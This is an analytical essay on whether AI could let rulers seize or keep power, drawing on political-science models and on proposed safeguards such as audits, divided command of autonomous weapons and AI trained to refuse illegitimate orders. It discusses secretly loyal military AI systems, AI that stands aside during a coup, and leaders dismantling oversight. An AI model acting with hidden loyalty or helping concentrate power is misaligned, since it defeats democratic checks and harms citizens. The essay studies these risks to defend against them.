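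Surveillance may already be easing the dictator's dilemma, even though it doesn't replace soldiers or police. If police can arrest the organisers before a crowd forms, the ruler has less need of the army and can keep it weak without taking Ben Ali's risk. The danger then comes from the agency that runs the surveillance. Dragu and Przeworski's *Preventive Repression* (2018) models the relationship between a ruler and his security agents and finds that moral hazard can arise there too, since the agents can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense or engage in corruption.

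Surveillance also has a weakness that better cameras will not fix. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model in which repression makes protest rarer but more effective, because people who march despite the danger show everyone how strongly they oppose the regime. If 20,000 people fill a city square even though they expect the police to identify them, the ruler will probably need soldiers to clear it, because surveillance systems like Sfera cannot. Machines that could clear the square would remove that need.

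### Whether AI would make dictatorships less secure

*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that AI will weaken dictatorships, partly because nobody can punish software. This matters little while the software's owner can still retrain it or switch it off. The article also argues that software cannot feel real loyalty to a nation or a party, but a dictator does not need loyalty from a system that reliably carries out orders.

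A more serious danger for the ruler is that many machines may share one fault. Thousands of drones running the same software could all fail at once or be taken over by the same hacker, whereas thousands of soldiers seldom all change their minds at the same moment. A ruler might therefore face fewer small acts of disobedience but a greater risk of sudden, complete collapse. The public would not necessarily benefit, since whoever hijacked the drones could use them against the public in the same way.

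The article's other argument is that AI will create large numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens when the regime's older methods of managing them no longer work. The danger to the ruler depends heavily on whether AI replaces office workers or soldiers first. If it replaces office workers first, the ruler will face millions of newly unemployed people while still depending on soldiers, some of whom have unemployed siblings. That could be more dangerous than anything the regime faced before. If it replaces soldiers first, the unemployed may be just as angry but have much less chance of winning.

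The ruler could also spend some of the proceeds of automation on the masses. Hadshar imagines something like this even in the United States, with elections continuing and voters choosing whoever offers the best handouts. In a dictatorship, handouts would probably keep people quiet for as long as the money lasted. But a monthly payment does not bind people to the regime as a party career does, because they have invested nothing in it and a rebel leader can promise to keep paying.

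### The crowd and the generals

Soldiers have power over a ruler largely because the ruler fears a mass uprising. Egypt's army could run its own businesses, and in 2011 could propose to control its own budget, because governments had long relied on it against their domestic opponents. Uprisings, in turn, have their best chance when soldiers stop protecting the ruler, as they did in Bucharest and Tunis. Machines that obeyed only the ruler and could suppress an uprising would weaken both checks on the ruler. The ruler could also add ten thousand drones without bringing another elite faction into the army, which would avoid the problem Paine describes.

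Even so, the ruler could lose one source of elite support. In Paine's Malaysian and South African cases, fear of the masses kept the elites united behind the government. If machines made an uprising hopeless, elites who had put up with a bad ruler for protection would no longer need him in particular, because any of them who could get control of the machines would be just as safe without him.

Getting to that point is also risky. If automation gradually made the army less indispensable, a government that began under military tutelage would pass through brinkmanship before it reached perfect political control. Svolik found that military intervention is most likely during brinkmanship, when the government and the army both have bargaining power and either can misjudge the other. A president in Gómez's position who started buying drones would enter brinkmanship while Batista still had his soldiers.

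## Seizing power in a democracy, and whether safeguards would hold

Svolik's theory does not cover working democracies, which is the main limit on applying it to AI-enabled coups. He explains how dictators keep or lose power where no independent authority can enforce agreements, while Davidson and colleagues wrote their recommendations for democracies, which have courts, legislatures and elections. Cuba's Congress removed Gómez out of fear of the army, but in a working democracy legislators can remove a president, and judges can overrule one, without anyone threatening violence.

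### What carries over to democracies

A president depends on other people's cooperation just as a dictator does. Soldiers have to deploy, prosecutors have to bring charges and officials have to run the elections. Davidson told AXRP that US military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so a president who wanted their help with a power grab would get little. An elected leader can also usurp power gradually, as dictators do in Svolik's account. The leader can fill a court with supporters one year and take over the election commission the next, and each step may look too small to justify a crisis.

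Svolik's claim that a promise is only as good as the injured party's ability to use force does not carry over to democracies. From the 1890s to the 1960s, the Democratic Party controlled the southern US states, partly by suppressing votes. The voters it shut out had no army, yet in 1944 the US Supreme Court struck down whites-only primary elections. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, cite this as an example of a third party enforcing the rules, since defying the court would have harmed the state governments too much. Losing is also safer in a democracy because a defeated party can run again, whereas a dictator's allies may lose everything in a failed rebellion.

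But courts have no soldiers. Their rulings work because officials carry them out, even against a president. Meng and colleagues point out that when an institution is stable, it is very hard to tell whether people follow its rules out of habit or because breaking them would bring a violent response, since no violence occurs in either case. Most democracies have never faced a test that would show which explanation is right. If rulings hold only because nobody would obey a president who defied them, a president with obedient machines could ignore the court. The country would then meet both of Svolik's conditions, that no independent authority exists and that force ultimately settles disputes. Automation may therefore turn a democracy that his theory describes poorly into a country it describes quite well.

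### How a minority could win

Democracies rarely have military coups, and one explanation is that soldiers expect each other to defend the government. Davidson told AXRP that he finds *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, fairly compelling. As Davidson describes it, Singh argues that soldiers badly want to avoid fighting each other, so in a crisis they side with whoever they expect to win. A government that its own army dislikes can survive because each soldier expects the others to defend it. A coup succeeds when soldiers all come to believe that the plotters have already won.

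Davidson infers that a minority of the armed forces could be enough to seize power. Even if most soldiers prefer the old government, they may all go along with a new one because they cannot safely ask each other what they think. He says a tenth of a country's military AI systems could also be enough, if that tenth were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing during a confused constitutional crisis.

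Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations are the main influence on whether allies rebel, because the stakes are too high. They think the distribution of power and the rewards on offer matter more. In their model, each ally privately gets a slightly different impression of the reward a challenger would give, and rebels only if it seems large enough. The reward required rises with the number of allies a rebellion needs, the benefits of staying loyal and the punishment for failure. These factors also determine the allies' beliefs, which still influence whether they rebel.

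They were writing about a dictator's allies, and Singh about soldiers, so both could be right. This makes little difference to Davidson's example, because machines that stand aside don't defend the government. If the plotter controlled ten of a hundred units and the other ninety stood aside, the ten would face no opposition. If half of the ninety defended the government, the ten would face 45. Programming military AI to stay neutral whenever authority is in doubt would therefore help whoever moved first.

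### The route through the presidency

A head of state may not need a coup of this kind. Presidents already command the armed forces, appoint senior officials and have emergency powers. A subordinate who would refuse a plainly illegal order has less reason to refuse an ambiguous one, and a court may take months to rule on it. Rapid progress in AI could look like an emergency that required central control of the most powerful systems. By the time opponents agreed that the president had gone too far, they might be unable to reverse what the president had done.

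If this is the more likely route, AI matters more for keeping power permanently than for seizing it. Stalin and Mao reached established autocracy without AI, but Stalin's colleagues returned to collective leadership after his death. Elected leaders who weaken their democracies usually still need officers, officials and some voters, while a leader with loyal AI might need none of them. The prospect of staying in power could also change how presidents behave earlier on, because they would have less reason to worry about what their successors will do to them.

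The record partly supports this argument. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have been robust to military coups but noticeably less robust to executive coups, and he named Venezuela and Hungary as countries where leaders gradually removed checks on their power. He also thinks a leader with far better AI than the opposition could have an advantage in the political manoeuvring before the final step. So AI might affect both whether leaders seize power and whether they keep it, and there is no good evidence yet on which effect would be larger.

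In a recent failed attempt, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down within about three hours, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out of the chamber, which Yoon denied. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April. The case shows that an abrupt executive coup is hard when soldiers hesitate, but it is less reassuring about a gradual one. AI would matter most as a replacement for those soldiers, since machines under Yoon's direct control might have cleared the building before the vote.

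### When institutions bind a ruler

Any safeguard against this route has to restrain someone entitled to give orders. Dictatorships have a similar problem, and many have tried to solve it with politburos, ruling councils and legislatures. Svolik examines these in the fourth chapter of his 2012 book, which develops his earlier work with Carles Boix.

In Boix and Svolik's model, only the ruler sees how much the regime has earned each year. When the ruler says there is nothing to share, the allies cannot tell whether the year was bad or the ruler is lying, so they have to consider rebelling every time. If a council reviews the accounts, the allies can reserve rebellion for when the ruler has cheated.

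The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. The allies are due 40 percent of the proceeds in a good year, six years in ten are good, and the other four yield nothing. The last two columns show how highly the ruler must value next year's gains, compared with this year's, to keep the agreement. A lower number means power-sharing is easier to sustain.

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Without a council | With a council |
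|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The council helps quite a lot if a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, and a little if the chance is 10 percent. If the chance is zero, it makes no difference, because the ruler loses nothing by cheating openly.

The model also shows how allies can lose the ability to threaten a ruler. Suppose anyone who wants to govern needs 60 percent of the power in the country. A ruler who personally holds 10 percent recruits allies who hold another 50. A rival can draw on the 40 percent outside the coalition and needs 20 more, so two-fifths of the allies must defect. If the ruler holds 30 percent, the allies hold only 30, and two-thirds of them must defect. At 40 percent all of them must, and beyond that nobody can govern without the ruler. An army of loyal drones would raise the ruler's own share.

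The history of the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, fits the model well. Its formal rules hardly changed after the purges of the 1930s, but Boix and Svolik describe how Stalin began making decisions with four to eight men he chose himself. They met informally, often late at night, and kept no records. Between 1950 and 1952, when Stalin was ill and often away from Moscow, the others met without him about forty times a year and rebuilt a system of committees with regular procedures.

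Svolik draws a similar contrast in China, where collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao but not Mao or Deng Xiaoping. Jiang's and Hu's colleagues had enough power to make the rules matter, though even Jiang kept the chairmanship of the military commission for almost two years after he gave up the party leadership in 2002. Later events are consistent with Svolik's view. China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, after Xi Jinping had removed many potential rivals, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022.

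Meng and colleagues turn this into a general test, under which a ruler shares power only if going back on the deal would hurt the ruler. Many Saudi citizens have well-paid government jobs, but the jobs give them no way to stop the state from taking those jobs away, so the state is sharing money and not power. A defence minister who controls troops can use them to resist being removed. Control over money can also protect a deal. After 1688, the English Parliament granted the Crown money for one year at a time, and the previous year's budget did not carry over if the two sides failed to agree. A king who broke the arrangement would soon have had trouble paying for a government.

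### Which safeguards redistribute power

Davidson and colleagues group the many safeguards they recommend into rules for using AI, technical measures to enforce the rules, and ways of empowering more people to prevent a coup. The safeguards fall into different groups under the test that Meng and colleagues use.

| Safeguards | What they do | What they need in order to restrain a leader |
|---|---|---|
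| Transparency, audits, protection for whistleblowers | Detect a power grab | People with the power to act on a warning |
| Several suppliers, divided command, shared access to AI | Redistribute power | Holders who stay independent of the leader |
| AI trained to follow the law | Restore the possibility of refusal | Training that the leader cannot reverse |

Audits could make secret loyalties much harder to hide. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see a model's inner workings, its training data and ideally the code used to train it. They also suggest recording a digital fingerprint of the model when training ends, so that later checks would reveal any tampering. Direct access matters because leaders can influence what their overseers learn. In *Ruling the Ruling Coalition*, Luo and Rozenas (2023) model an autocrat who is bound by a power-sharing agreement but uses control over information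 inside the ruling coalition to preserve and consolidate power. An AI company that wrote its own summary for auditors would have a similar opportunity to influence what they learn.

A legislature that discovers a new drone fleet obeys only the president still needs some way to stop the fleet from entering service. Control of the budget might be enough before delivery, but afterwards it might not be, unless the fleet needed parts or software that the legislature could withhold. As in the English arrangement, permission could lapse unless legislators renewed it, and the machines would then stop working. This would be a stronger safeguard than an off-switch that legislators had to reach in a crisis, but it would also give a foreign enemy an obvious target.

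Dividing control of military AI comes closest to the power-sharing that Svolik describes. Davidson and colleagues propose two versions. In one, different officers command separate groups of autonomous weapons. In the other, a large group of weapons acts only when several people approve, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

The first version conflicts with Davidson's own inference from Singh. If ten officers each command a tenth of the weapons, and a tenth can win while the rest stand aside, any of the ten could attempt a coup. The arrangement is safe only if the other nine would probably resist. Under the second version, if three of five officials must approve, a plotter needs two accomplices. But any three officials could also block a legitimate defence of the country, so armed forces may resist such a rule, especially in wartime.

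Using several suppliers reduces the risk of one company's secretly loyal systems taking over the whole military. Davidson and colleagues add that the suppliers must not all rely on the same AI project to design their weapons, because that project could then compromise all of them. They also want legislators, auditors and others to have access to powerful AI, so that a president or chief executive is not the only person with good strategic advice. Some capabilities are too dangerous to share that widely, so Davidson and colleagues would give advanced hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems and keep weapons research under the supervision of several government bodies.

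### AI that refuses

Automation replaces soldiers who might refuse unlawful orders, but developers could train the machines to refuse them too. Davidson and colleagues also raise the more speculative idea of barring autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then suppress an uprising, so a ruler facing a crisis like Romania's in 1989 would still need soldiers willing to do it.

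Anthropic has adopted a version of this for its AI model, Claude. In January 2026 it published a document, which it uses in training, describing the values it wants Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes a passage saying that just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." This is close to what Davidson and colleagues recommend, and it applies to the company's executives as well as to governments.

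*Claude's Constitution* applies less widely than the passage suggests. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote it for Anthropic's "mainline, general-access Claude models", and say that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* adds that the document does not govern military deployments, where a refusal would matter most for a coup. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude might not always behave as they intend.

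Even a perfectly trained model would leave two difficulties. First, it would have to decide what counts as illegitimate, perhaps while a president and a court disagreed about the law. Second, its refusal to help would stop a plotter who depended on it, but could not by itself stop one who had other forces.

Anthropic can also change Claude's constitution. Askell and colleagues expect to revise it as circumstances change, and the blogger thezvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is much too early to make it hard to amend. Keeping it easy to amend is reasonable because it probably contains mistakes, but this means that its protection against Anthropic's leaders depends partly on those leaders leaving that protection in place.

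### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be powerful enough to dismantle almost any safeguard on the list first. Davidson and colleagues accept that this is a real risk, but they argue that the safeguards would still reduce the danger substantially.

Some safeguards cannot be removed without another party's consent. A government cannot rewrite an AI company's terms of service on its own, for example. In a 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to operate lethal autonomous weapons, according to a University of Oxford commentary (2026). The department could not make the company agree. But in March it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and it signed a contract with OpenAI for substitute systems, according to the same commentary. Having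 several suppliers protects a country against one disloyal company, but it also lets a government replace a company that refuses its demands. Terms of service would bind a determined government only if enough suppliers insisted on similar ones.

The commentary argues that protections built into the AI itself would be stronger than contractual limits, partly because outsiders can rarely monitor what a state does in the name of national security. Built-in protections would probably be harder to ignore in daily use, but a government could avoid them if it were able to obtain a model without them or retrain one.

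Davidson and colleagues also expect other powerful people to defend safeguards that benefit them. Legislators who receive reports on military AI, for example, would lose influence if the reports stopped. This is Svolik's mechanism in a democracy, and it has the same weakness. It works only while those people have enough power to punish the leader. A leader who understood this might weaken the committee that receives the reports before trying to stop them.

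It also helps if safeguards impose little burden. A president can plausibly complain that a slow approval process endangers the country, but has no such excuse for abolishing a check that takes a few seconds. In Svolik's model, allies hesitate to rebel because a leader's suspicious move may have an innocent explanation. An attempt to abolish such a quick check would have fewer innocent explanations, so it would be a clearer warning.

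Another reply, which does not depend on the balance of power, is that safeguards may discourage people from trying. Davidson and colleagues suggest that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act if they had the means but would not work for years to get them. A chief executive who had to deceive a security team, several auditors and a board might never form the plan. This seems plausible, but the effort required would do little to deter someone who has already decided to try.

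Their last reason for hope is that nobody knows yet who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have an interest in preventing it. That interest weakens as leaders learn how strong their own position is. Meng and colleagues describe research which found that African presidents who took office in a weak position, such as Ahmadou Ahidjo in Cameroon, had to share power to avoid a coup, while those who began strong, such as Félix Houphouët-Boigny in Côte d'Ivoire, could govern without such constraints. A president who expects a rival party to inherit the military's AI systems has a selfish reason to accept limits on them now, but would lose that reason once confident of never having to hand them over.
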